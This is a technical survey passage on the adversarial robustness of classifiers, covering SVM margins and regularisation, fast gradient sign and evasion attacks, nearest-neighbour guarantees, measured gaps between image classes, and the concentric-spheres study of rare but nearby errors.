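An example with no shortfall keeps the full radius of 1/‖w‖. A shortfall between 0 and 1 reduces the radius to (1 − ξ_i)/‖w‖, and an example with a shortfall above 1 is on the wrong side. A low C penalises shortfalls only lightly and favours short weight vectors. This is a form of regularisation, the general name for penalties that restrain a model during training. On the noisy pictures, a soft-margin SVM mislabelled 2.2% of the training set, and its boundary was only about 3 degrees from the reference. Accepting errors on about 220 pictures left the average picture roughly twenty times as far from the boundary.

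Tanay and Griffin saw a similar effect on real digits when they trained SVMs to separate 3s from 7s with seven values of C between 0.00001 and 10. The angle rose from about 4 degrees at the lowest C to about 83 at the highest, which by the formula above cuts the average distance to an eighth. The test error was lowest at C = 0.01. Above that, the training error approached zero while the test error rose, so more regularisation could increase both the accuracy and the average distance of an overfitted SVM. Below 0.01, more regularisation still increased the distance but reduced the accuracy.

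*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* extends the experiment to every pair of digits, with 81 SVMs for each, and again shows the lowest test error at an intermediate setting. How far the boundary turns depends on the pair, and the paper contrasts 7s and 9s, which are hard to tell apart, with 0s and 1s. *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* describes a similar trade-off on photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The best linear classifier was right 3.0% of the time over 1,000 categories. A strongly regularised one was right 1.6% of the time, but the changes needed to fool it were noticeable. A weakly regularised one reached 2.8%, but nearly invisible changes made it give wrong labels with 100% confidence. The digit experiments are better evidence about how high accuracy can occur together with fragility, because these ImageNet classifiers are so inaccurate.

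This turn is the boundary tilting of the previous section, where the data did not vary at all in the second direction. Tanay and Griffin also calculate a case where the data vary slightly in that direction. The data are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 in the first direction and a millionth in the second. Turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the second direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. If the class averages differ only in the first direction, the same turn reduces the average distance to the boundary to less than a sixth of what it was.

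### Changing the measure of distance

An SVM maximises an L2 margin, which can be a poor guide to the L-infinity margin. If no input number changes by more than ε, the score can change by at most ε × ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The guaranteed L-infinity radius is therefore 1/‖w‖₁.

Suppose every pixel in one class of 784-pixel pictures is 0.02 above a common background, and every pixel in the other class is 0.02 below it. A boundary midway between the classes has an L2 margin of 0.02 × √784, or 0.56, but an L-infinity margin of only 0.02, about five brightness steps. If the classes instead differed in a single pixel, 0.56 above the background in one class and 0.56 below it in the other, both margins would be 0.56. In 784 dimensions, the L-infinity margin can be anything from 1/28 of the L2 margin to the full L2 margin.

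The most damaging L-infinity change moves every input number by ε against the correct class, as in the linear explanation. *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* gives an example with ten input numbers, ten weights of +1 or −1 and a score of −3. Moving each number by 0.5 in the direction of its weight adds 5 to the score and raises the estimated probability of the other class from 5% to 88%. The L-infinity radius of that input is 3/10, or 0.3.

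Goodfellow and colleagues turned this calculation into an attack on any network. Let J be the training loss at x, and let ∇ₓJ be its gradient, the list of rates at which J rises with each pixel. Their fast gradient sign method adds

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓJ).

The fast gradient sign method requires only one gradient calculation because it treats the network as linear near the input x. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, the method is exact, so no other change within the same L-infinity limit lowers the correct class's score further. In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a logistic regression trained to distinguish 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after a step of 0.25 per pixel.

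"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" bases its case for the linear explanation first on the precision of images. An ordinary image file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond when every pixel changes by less than that, but a weighted sum does. In the paper's best-known example, changing each pixel by 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, a deep ImageNet network, gave to a photograph.

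The linear account may also explain why different models make the same errors. If separately trained models learn roughly the same weights, shifting an input in the same direction can mislead all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues took images that fooled a deep network and gave them to a softmax classifier and to a network of Gaussian units, which respond only near a stored point. Among the images that each model misclassified, the softmax classifier chose the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time and the Gaussian network did so 54.3% of the time. They took this as evidence that linear behaviour causes a good part of the sharing, though not all of it.

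*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) rejects the linear hypothesis and re-examines the classifier of 3s and 7s. The sign step is the strongest possible L-infinity attack on that classifier, but its L2 length is larger than necessary. Many weights around the edge of the picture are close to zero, and taking the sign turns them into full-size changes. Moving along the weights themselves produces a nearly identical error rate with less distortion. Tanay and Griffin's figures support this. They needed a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 to make a linear SVM mislabel 99% of its test digits, while a sign step of 0.25 has a length of about 7.

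Their measurements on the enlarged digits support their objection that high dimension alone does not make small changes more powerful. The SVMs for the small and the large digits both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took changes with an L2 length of 4.6 at 28 by 28 pixels and 31 at 200 by 200, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The linear classifier for the pictures with black and white halves is a second counterexample, since it had no nearby errors in 10,000 dimensions. They conclude that linearity and high dimension are not enough to cause nearby errors, and that the boundary must also lie close to the data.

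The objection seems right, but dimension still matters. Extra pixels let a classifier be very accurate on a faint signal, without lowering the change per pixel that it tolerates. With the earlier signal of 0.02 per pixel and independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 added to every pixel, a classifier that sees one pixel is right 54% of the time. One that sums all 784 pixels has a signal of 15.7 against noise of 5.6, a ratio of 2.8, and is right 99.7% of the time. Yet a change of 0.04 per pixel against the signal, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, reduces its accuracy to 0.3%.

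### Margins in feature space

Many classes cannot be separated by a flat boundary in pixel space. A kernel SVM therefore represents each input x by a list of features Φ(x), which may be infinitely long, and looks for a flat boundary in the space of those features. Training needs only the dot products of these lists, and a kernel function k(x, x′) computes the dot product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′) directly from x and x′, without computing either list.

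The hard-margin proof carries over, but its guarantee now concerns features. No displacement of Φ(x_i) shorter than γ = 1/‖w‖ can flip a training example. To turn γ into a distance between pictures, we need to know how far the features move when the picture moves. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, obtain this from the kernel:

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′).

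The Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), where σ sets the distance over which similarity fades. It equals 1 when the two inputs are the same, so moving a picture by a distance r gives a squared displacement of

2 − 2 exp(−r²/(2σ²)).

Because 1 − exp(−t) never exceeds t, the squared distance the features move is at most r²/σ², so they move by at most r/σ. Flipping the prediction requires them to move by at least γ, so r must be at least γσ. With γ = 0.1 and σ = 5, the prediction is stable out to an L2 distance of 0.5 from every training example.

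This guarantee holds in input space, but γ and σ are not independent. A Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct training points, but when σ is very small, it does so by making each point dissimilar to all the others. The feature vectors are then almost perpendicular, and separating n of them, half in each class, requires a weight vector of length about √n. With 10,000 examples, γ is about 0.01, so the guaranteed radius is only about a hundredth of σ, which is already small. The true radius may be much larger, since most displacements in feature space do not correspond to any picture. Xu and colleagues therefore describe robustness in feature space as the stronger requirement.

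A polynomial kernel such as (x·x′)^p gives no equivalent radius that holds everywhere, because the same change in the input moves the features more when the input is farther from the origin. For single numbers and p = 2, the feature is x². Increasing it by 1 takes the input from 1 to about 1.41, but from 100 only to 100.005, so γ = 1 guarantees a radius of about 0.41 near the first input and 0.005 near the second. Limiting the size of the inputs restores a bound. For example, an image with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 is a vector of length at most 28, so for p = 3, moving it by r shifts the features by at most 3 × 28² × r = 2,352r. The radius is therefore at least γ/2,352, though γ itself can be correspondingly large in such features.

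Without some smoothness in the kernel, the input radius can shrink to zero. Xu and colleagues describe a kernel that equals 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. An SVM using it can label every training example correctly, with a positive margin in feature space. Every other input gets the sign of the bias term b, so the error rate on new examples stays as high as 50%. If one class has fewer examples, b has the other class's sign, and even the slightest change to a training example from the smaller class flips its label.

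Whitening, a common preprocessing step, can do similar damage to a linear SVM. It re-expresses each picture in terms of the directions in which the training pictures vary, then rescales those directions to have equal variance. Tanay and Griffin whitened the 3s and 7s and trained a soft-margin SVM on the result, with C chosen for accuracy. Its test error was 1.5%, but the distance in pixel space between a digit and its adversarial example was on the order of 10⁻¹⁸. Rounding errors had left a trace of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified it enormously. A classifier this extreme is also sensitive to random changes, despite its accuracy on natural digits. The SVM had kept its weights short in the whitened space, but this did not keep the boundary away from the pictures in pixel space.

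### Regularisation as protection against disturbances

Xu and colleagues also proved that a regularised SVM is the solution to a problem about disturbed data. The loss of an example is its shortfall, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). Imagine an opponent who can move the training examples before anyone adds up the losses, as long as the lengths of all the moves total no more than c. If no flat boundary separates the data, the classifier that minimises the worst total loss is also the one that minimises

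c‖w‖ + (total loss on the unmoved examples).

This is the soft-margin SVM, except that the length of w is not squared, which only changes the value of the constant.

Moving one example by δ raises its loss by at most ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖, so moves that total c can add at most c‖w‖. Because the data are not separable, at least one example is already on the wrong side, and its loss rises at the full rate when the opponent pushes it directly away from the boundary. The opponent can reach the maximum by moving only that example, by the full distance c, so the penalty c‖w‖ is exactly the most loss the opponent can add. Other ways of measuring distance give other penalties. For example, an L-infinity limit gives c‖w‖₁. According to *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011), this equivalence provides a geometric interpretation that clarifies what the SVM's tuning parameter does.

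The theorem limits the opponent to moving the training examples by a combined distance of c, so "robust" here does not mean that every example is stable out to a distance c. With c = 1 and 10,000 examples, the opponent can move one example by 1, or all of them by 0.0001 each. If each could move by c independently, the total could reach 10,000c, and Xu and colleagues consider a classifier designed for that case overly conservative. The theorem also concerns total loss, not the number of changed labels. In the proof, the opponent's best move pushes a misclassified example further onto the wrong side of the boundary, which increases the loss without changing any label.

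On separable data, the penalty is only an upper bound on the loss that moving the points can add. In the two-point example, the classifier with w = (1, 1) gives both points an output margin of 2. If c is 0.5, no permitted move brings either margin below 1, so the worst loss is zero, while the penalty is 0.71. The equality can also fail for SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, because that kernel always separates distinct examples. The equivalence therefore needs data that are not separable, and it gives no guarantee for any particular example, unlike the hard-margin theorem, which covers every training example when the data are separable.

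Goodfellow and colleagues derived a version for logistic regression in which every example can move by ε in L-infinity distance. Training on the worst case then amounts to subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from each output margin before computing the loss. They noted that, unlike an ordinary penalty on ‖w‖₁, this penalty can fade once the classifier is confident enough about its examples.

Xu and colleagues also argue that regularised SVMs generalise because they are robust. They treat the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set and match each test example with a training example that has the same label and lies within a distance c. As both sets grow, the share of test examples with a match approaches 100%, and the regularisation penalty limits the loss on those examples. The proof divides the input space into cells with sides of c/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. For 784 pixels and c =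 1, there are 28⁷⁸⁴ cells, more than 10¹¹³⁴, so the argument describes what happens with unlimited data and gives no radius for an actual MNIST test digit.

### Attacks on trained SVMs

Computer security researchers were attacking SVMs before the 2013 network experiments became widely known. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a paper that dates from 2013, considers an attacker who wants a malicious file to pass a detector. Earlier attacks had worked only on linear classifiers and some others with simple boundaries, but the paper's attack applied to any classifier whose score has a gradient, including kernel SVMs and neural networks.

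The attack works like projected gradient descent, lowering a malicious example's score while staying within a set distance of the original. It continues past the decision boundary because slightly adjusting the detector's threshold would catch an example that had only just crossed. For a linear SVM, the gradient is the weight vector w everywhere, so the path is straight until it reaches the distance limit. For a kernel SVM, the gradient is a weighted sum of kernel gradients, one for each training example.

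With a Gaussian kernel, each term in that sum shrinks towards zero as the input moves away from the training data. The search can then stall in a flat region far from any example without crossing the boundary, which is one way a failed attack can make a classifier look more stable than it is. To counter this, Biggio and colleagues added a term to the search that draws it towards regions where harmless examples are common.

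They tested the method on handwritten digits and on detecting malicious PDF files, and reported that such detectors were easy to evade. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) adds that an attacker can reliably evade a detector without its exact score, by training a substitute classifier on similar data and attacking that instead. In a demonstration that *AdversariaLib* (2016) adapts from the 2013 work, gradient descent alters a handwritten 3 until a linear SVM labels it a 7.

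The attacks are consistent with the margin theorem, since they start from test examples and can move them farther than 1/‖w‖. They do show that maximising the training margin is not enough to withstand a search for errors. They are weaker evidence about how close the nearest errors are, because Biggio and colleagues varied the distance limit to represent stronger and weaker attackers. Whether a change is visible also doesn't matter in a PDF file, where the attacker can add content but cannot easily remove it.

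The digit experiments are more relevant to whether the changes are invisible. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) attacks logistic regression on 0s and 1s, one of the easier pairs, and shows misclassified digits that look remarkably similar to the originals. Tanay and Griffin reached the opposite conclusion about 3s and 7s, which suggests that visibility is partly a matter of judgement.

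Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the shallow network of Gaussian units. A sign step of 0.25 per pixel gave it an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST, far below the softmax classifier's. Its average confidence was 1.2% on the altered digits it misclassified, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Its confidence drops because its scores fall as an input moves away from the stored points, while a linear score keeps growing. The same locality limits its accuracy, since Gaussian units do not recognise a digit after any substantial transformation. When the researchers built deeper networks from units with this kind of resistance, they found high error even on the training set.

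## Nearest-neighbour classification, stable near its examples but often inaccurate

The network of Gaussian units resisted attack because each unit responded only near a stored point. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier relies entirely on stored points, keeping every training picture with its label and giving a new picture the label of the closest one. Its answer is therefore guaranteed to stay the same within some distance of each training example, and unlike the hard-margin SVM, it doesn't need a flat boundary that separates the classes. On small colour photographs, though, it gets most new pictures wrong.

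### Half the distance to the nearest other label

Let x be a training example, and let D be the distance from x to the nearest training example with a different label. Move x to a point x′ at a distance r, where r is less than D/2. For every training example z with a different label, the triangle inequality gives

dist(x′, z) ≥ dist(x, z) − dist(x, x′) ≥ D − r > r = dist(x′, x).

So x is closer to x′ than any such z is. The training example closest to x′ must therefore have the same label as x, so the prediction stays the same.

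The proof works for both L2 and L-infinity distance, as long as the classifier uses the same distance to find its neighbours. The result is also a case of the m/L rule. The score here is the distance to the nearest differently labelled example minus the distance to the nearest example with the same label as x. At x this score is D, and a move of length r can lower it by at most 2r, so m/L is D/2. The label jumps at the boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) illustrates this with two points and a boundary halfway between them.

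The guarantee protects whatever label the training example has. If someone mislabelled a picture, the classifier is reliably wrong all around it.

### Accuracy on new pictures

A training picture is its own nearest neighbour, so training accuracy is 100% unless identical pictures have different labels. Around practically every training picture there is also a radius within which the classification provably stays the same. For new pictures, the tutorial *Image Classification* gives an accuracy of 35.4% on CIFAR-10 with L2 distance between raw pixels, and slightly more with the sum of the absolute differences. Guessing would score 10%. By contrast, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues tested was right on most test pictures but on almost none of the attacked copies.

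Nearest-neighbour classification does much better on handwritten digits. *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (2022) confirms an error rate of 3.09% on MNIST, about twice that of the best MNIST network in the 2013 experiments. Adding copies of the training digits shifted by one pixel in each of eight directions reduces the error to 2.3%, so part of the error comes from test digits that have no close match in the training set. *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* compares photographs with their nearest training images and similarly concludes that the dataset is too small to contain examples of everything in its test set. Cats and dogs, for instance, appear in many poses, and sometimes only the head is visible.

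With unlimited data the method would be far better. Cover and Hart proved that, under fairly general conditions, its error rate would then be at most twice the lowest rate any classifier could achieve. If the classes do not overlap, that lowest rate is zero. Researchers can at least partly measure whether real image classes overlap.

### The measured gap between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four image collections for the closest pairs of pictures with different labels. For every training and test picture, they found the nearest training picture from another class by exact search in L-infinity distance. The collections were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN, which contains digits from photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes built from part of ImageNet.

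| Collection | Smallest distance between training pictures of different classes | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture of another class | Change tested, ε | Training distance as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

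If two pictures with different labels are less than 2ε apart, some point lies within ε of both, and no classifier can give that point both labels. In all four collections, pictures with different labels are more than 2ε apart. The gap is smallest relative to ε in SVHN, where it is three times ε. The values of ε tested for MNIST and Restricted ImageNet are small by the usual standards, but the gaps would still exceed 2ε at the common limits of 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for Restricted ImageNet.

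Yang and colleagues left out a few pictures that were very noisy or appeared under two different labels. SVHN contains one image twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and Restricted ImageNet has three images that appear as both cat and dog.

For a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses L-infinity distance, the CIFAR-10 gap guarantees a radius of at least 0.106 around every training picture. That is 27 brightness steps, more than three times the usual limit of eight. (The 35.4% accuracy belongs to the L2 version, and the L-infinity version need not score the same.)

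A control experiment in the same paper, in which Yang and colleagues gave the pictures random labels, helps explain the poor accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to the nearest training picture with a different label was 0.476 with random labels and 0.479 with the real ones. With ten random labels, a picture's nearest neighbour has a different label nine times in ten, so 0.476 is close to the average distance to the nearest picture of any kind. A CIFAR-10 photograph's nearest neighbour from another class is therefore hardly farther away than its nearest neighbour overall, and L-infinity distance gives very little information about what the photograph shows. The gap was larger on MNIST, where the average was 0.902 with random labels and 0.990 with the real ones.

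### A classifier built from distances to whole classes

Suppose that any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, counting every picture that could ever occur and not only the ones in the collection. Yang and colleagues call such data r-separated. They define one score per class,

f_i(x) = dist(x, class i) / r,

where the distance runs to the closest member of the class, and they choose the class with the *lowest* score. A picture that belongs to class y has f_y = 0, and all its other scores are at least 2. Moving the picture by less than r changes every distance by less than r, and so every score by less than 1. The score for y stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the label cannot change. This classifier has a test accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 100% at any distance below r.

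Because such a classifier exists, the fragility of trained networks cannot be explained by classes lying so close together that any accurate boundary has to pass near the pictures. The classes do touch in Zhang and colleagues' example with alternating stripes. For the four image collections, however, these measurements indicate that an accurate boundary need not pass within the usual distances of the pictures. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is "not intrinsic" for image classification.

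This conclusion assumes that the collections fairly represent the full classes. Adding examples can only reduce the smallest distance found between classes or leave it unchanged, and Yang and colleagues accept that the classes may come close together somewhere. They argue that such close pairs must be rare, because none turned up between the test and training sets.

Other researchers' work on the benchmarks supports these findings. They used optimal transport, a method for measuring how far apart two distributions are, to calculate the lowest robust error that any classifier could have on standard datasets. Yang and colleagues report that this minimum is zero at typical distances. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also describes estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 that are lower than the errors of the best defences, and later work in which robustness improves as the classes move apart.

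The harder problem is that nobody has the full classes. If the training pictures are used instead, the construction becomes the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, with the accuracy already described. Even when the CIFAR-10 training pictures were given random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled pictures was 0.125, twice the 0.062 required. A stable classifier that fits those labels on the training pictures therefore exists, although no method could learn to predict such labels for new pictures. Separation is thus little evidence that a sample is enough to learn from.

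Yang and colleagues also trained networks on the test set to check that an ordinary network design can represent a stable solution. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network correctly classified 100% of the test pictures, and 99.99% after an attack with a limit of 0.031. Without the test set, a network trained on attacked pictures withstood attack on about 93% of its training pictures but only 44% of the test pictures. Yang and colleagues therefore blame current training methods, which either leave the scores too steep near the data or fail to extend stability to new pictures.

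### How densely the examples must lie

With enough data from separated classes, the nearest-neighbour classifier becomes accurate and stable. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, prove that on r-separated data its robust accuracy approaches 100% at every distance below r. As the sample grows, the training examples fill out each class, while examples from different classes remain at least 2r apart.

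A method can become accurate without becoming stable. In one counterexample, two equally common classes lie on a line, with positives spread between 0 and 0.25 and negatives between 0.5 and 1. A histogram classifier keeps halving the line until no cell holds too many examples, then takes a majority vote in each cell. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 stays empty, and empty cells count as negative by default. The classifier labels all real data correctly, but moving a positive example between 0.15 and 0.25 by 0.1 can put it in the empty cell. Those examples are a fifth of the data, so robust accuracy at 0.1 stays at 80% however large the sample. The gap between the classes is wide enough for a classifier to be robust at this distance, but the histogram puts its boundary at the positive edge of the gap.

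If the classes overlap, more data weakens the one-neighbour guarantee, because the nearest differently labelled example keeps getting closer. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri analyse a remedy called adversarial pruning, which discards the fewest training examples needed to leave the classes 2r apart. Like the soft-margin SVM, it accepts errors on some examples to keep a margin around the rest. Another remedy is to let several neighbours vote. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) proposes a different ideal classifier for overlapping classes and proves that the number of voters must grow faster than the logarithm of the sample size to approach it.

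Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, calculate how dense the sample must be. They treat each class as a surface with few dimensions inside a space with many, and ask for the right label everywhere within ε of the surfaces. Let R be half the gap between the closest classes. An altered picture within ε of its own class is at least 2R − ε from any other. If every point on a surface has a training example within δ, the altered picture is at most ε + δ from an example of its own class. The nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore right everywhere in the region if

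δ ≤ 2(R − ε).

They compare nearest-neighbour classification with a learner that guarantees the right label inside a ball of radius R around each training example and guarantees nothing outside the balls. This learner is their model of adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst changes an attack can find near each example. Every altered picture must fall inside some ball to be guaranteed the right label, which requires δ ≤ R − ε, half the spacing that nearest-neighbour classification allows.

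Halving the spacing on a surface with k dimensions takes about 2^k times as many examples. For two parallel flat surfaces, where Khoury and Hadfield-Menell work out the exact requirements, the ball-based learner needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier. With R = 1, ε = 0.5 and k = 20, the factor is about 18,000.

The balls cover little of the region around a surface because most of that region lies off the surface, in the many extra directions in which the data do not vary. In one experiment, the classes were two squares of side 20, placed 2 apart, with 450 training points in all. Balls of radius 1 around those points cover all of both squares, but in 500 dimensions, by the paper's bound, they fill at most 0.7% of the region within 1 of the squares. The set of points closest to a given example, by contrast, extends far in the extra directions.

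Adversarially trained networks failed on the squares at distances below 1, and at shorter distances as the number of dimensions increased. Even with 6,498 training points, they were less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450, which made no errors. The test favours the nearest-neighbour method, because if both squares use the same grid of training points, the method's decision boundary lies exactly halfway between the squares.

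Photographs are far less dense than this. For CIFAR-10 in L-infinity distance, R is at most 0.106, so with ε at 0.031 the nearest-neighbour condition requires a training example within about 0.15 of every possible picture. The random-label averages suggest that a test picture's nearest training picture is typically about 0.47 away, three times too far. If each class varies in about 20 dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimated, closing that gap would take roughly 3²⁰, or 3.5 billion, times as many photographs. This calculation is rough, and the condition is sufficient but not always necessary, but it shows why the guarantee doesn't extend beyond the training pictures.

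Nearest-neighbour classification has mixed results on MNIST. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked an adversarially trained network with changes of up to 0.5 per pixel, which reduced its accuracy to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier still labelled 78% of the same images correctly. But those images were made to fool the network. When they attacked the nearest-neighbour classifier directly, by moving each digit away from neighbours of its own class and towards those of other classes, they fooled it, and the network resisted the attack. Many of the successful images had begun to look like the wrong digit. By their account, one looked like an 8 to most people, but the network still classified it as a 0 with 91% confidence. They count that as an error by the network, which seems reasonable, and it means that some of the nearest-neighbour classifier's apparent failures occurred because the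 digit itself had changed.

### Separated classes can still be hard to learn

A network may also need to be much larger to keep its boundary far from both classes than to label the data correctly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give an example with two circles of radius 1 and 3, one inside the other. A ReLU network, the common kind that replaces negative values with zero, has a boundary made of flat pieces, which in two dimensions are straight segments. Three segments are enough to separate the circles, but a boundary that stays 0.9 away from both needs at least eight, and one that stays 0.99 away needs at least 23. For spheres, the required number of pieces can grow exponentially with the dimension.

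*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves a related limit for data that are both well separated and linearly separable. A flat boundary can label such data correctly but may pass very close to them, and one that stays farther away may have to be far more complex. For some distributions of this kind, a ReLU network must be exponentially large in the input dimension to get its robust test error below a fixed level, although an exponentially smaller network can reach high robust accuracy on the training set. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) accepts the measured CIFAR-10 gap of 0.21 but similarly argues that, without some further regularity in how labels depend on images, the worst-case network size still grows very rapidly with dimension.

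These are worst cases, and photographs may well be easier. The number of extra examples needed for stability, at least, depends on how much of the gap between classes the classifier has to use. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies classes that a flat boundary can separate with a margin of r. The number of examples needed for accuracy can be independent of the dimension, while the number needed for stability out to the full r can grow with it. When the classes are much farther apart than the required radius, stability no longer takes extra examples. The CIFAR-10 gap is more than three times the minimum needed for stability at 8/255, which is encouraging, but no flat boundary in pixel space comes close to separating its ten classes.

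## Concentric spheres, where errors are rare yet close to every point

Theories about where a network's errors lie are hard to test on photographs, because nobody can write down the distribution that photographs come from. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, therefore studies an artificial problem with two classes of points, one on each of two concentric spheres. Researchers can generate unlimited new examples, and a point's distance from the centre gives its correct label.

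### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Each input is a list of 500 numbers. Points in the first class lie at a distance of 1 from the origin, points in the second at 1.3, and the two classes are equally common. To generate an example, the researchers drew 500 independent Gaussian numbers and rescaled them so that the point lay at the distance for its class, which spreads the points evenly over each sphere. A rule that assigns a point to the second class if its distance from the origin is more than 1.15 labels every point correctly, and its boundary is 0.15 away from both classes. An accurate and stable classifier therefore exists, as it does for the image collections that Yang and colleagues measured.

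Gilmer and colleagues first trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden units on 50 million different points. They then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and saw no errors. With 95% confidence, the error rate on each sphere is therefore below about 3 in 10 million.

They then searched for errors using projected gradient descent, rescaling the point after every step so that it stayed on its own sphere. This ensured that the search never changed a point's true label. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error it found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

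A distance of 0.18 is more than half the gap between the classes, since moving a point 0.3 straight outwards changes its true label. But the changes that the search found leave the length at exactly 1, so they would not affect a classifier that had learned to measure length.

Two-dimensional slices through the origin show how the network's decision boundary can look right almost everywhere. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary was close to a circle midway between the classes. In a slice that contained the direction of a bad error, the boundary was badly warped, and the network confidently assigned some points at a distance of more than 2 from the origin to the inner sphere. In a slice along two such directions, the network mislabelled the entire circle of outer-sphere points. A circle takes up so little of a sphere in 500 dimensions that random testing never found these errors.

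The effect depended on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the same kind of network made no errors after training on only 100 points. Between 10 and 90 dimensions, the search stopped finding errors as training went on, though it may have missed some. In 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7, and in 500 dimensions at about 0.18.

### An ellipsoid that is wrong along most axes

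To see how a classifier can be so accurate and still have these errors, Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose hidden units square their inputs. After a suitable rotation of the axes, its score for a point z is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

and a positive score means "outer sphere". The boundary is an ellipsoid, and the coefficients α show exactly where it is wrong. The point one unit along axis i belongs to the inner sphere and scores α_i − 1, so the network mislabels it if α_i is above 1. The point 1.3 units along the same axis belongs to the outer sphere and scores 1.69α_i − 1, so the network mislabels it if α_i is below about 0.59. The network is perfect if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1, and has errors if even one does not.

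A random point almost never lies near an axis. Its length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so its score depends mostly on the average coefficient, and high accuracy requires only that this average be near 0.8.

Suppose that half the coefficients are 0.3 and half are 1.3. All of them are wrong, but their average is 0.8. By the paper's normal approximation, this classifier mislabels about 2 in a billion points on the inner sphere. A typical inner point has half its squared length along the axes with a coefficient of 1.3. Its label changes once that share reaches 70%, which takes a move of only about 0.21 along the sphere.

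Networks trained on a limited sample behaved much the same way. The squaring network, which had found a perfect solution with unlimited data, got most of its coefficients wrong when trained on a million points, yet it made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere. According to the paper's text, 325 of the 500 coefficients were wrong and the estimated error rate was 10⁻²⁰, but the histogram caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. The discrepancy matters little here, since no practical test set could detect either error rate.

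Gilmer and colleagues also started a network with all its coefficients correct, then trained it on the million points. The average loss fell, but the worst loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Training rewarded greater confidence on typical points, even when that meant spoiling a perfect boundary.

A classifier can ignore most of the input and still be very accurate. In 2,000 dimensions, a rule that sums the squares of only 38% of the coordinates has an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. A network may therefore need far fewer units to make errors extremely rare than to eliminate them.

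### How close the errors must be

Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any classifier that mislabels a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most on the order of z/√n. Here n is the number of dimensions and z is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability μ.

The proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shape of a given size has the least area within any given distance of it. On a sphere, that shape is a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off. So if errors cover 1% of the sphere, the average distance from the other points to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single cap.

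A point's distance from the cap depends on its height, meaning its coordinate in the direction of the cap's centre. On a unit sphere in n dimensions, where n is large, the height of a random point is close to Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. A cap that holds a share μ of the sphere must therefore begin at a height of about z/√n, where z is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability μ. A typical point has a height near 0, so it is about z/√n from the cap, or z/22.4 in 500 dimensions.

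| Error rate | z | Typical distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.14 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 0.21 |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 0.27 |

Reducing the error rate a thousandfold, from 0.1% to one in a million, increases the average distance to the nearest error by only about half. The next thousandfold reduction increases it by about a quarter. These are best cases, and errors arranged in any other way would be closer on average.

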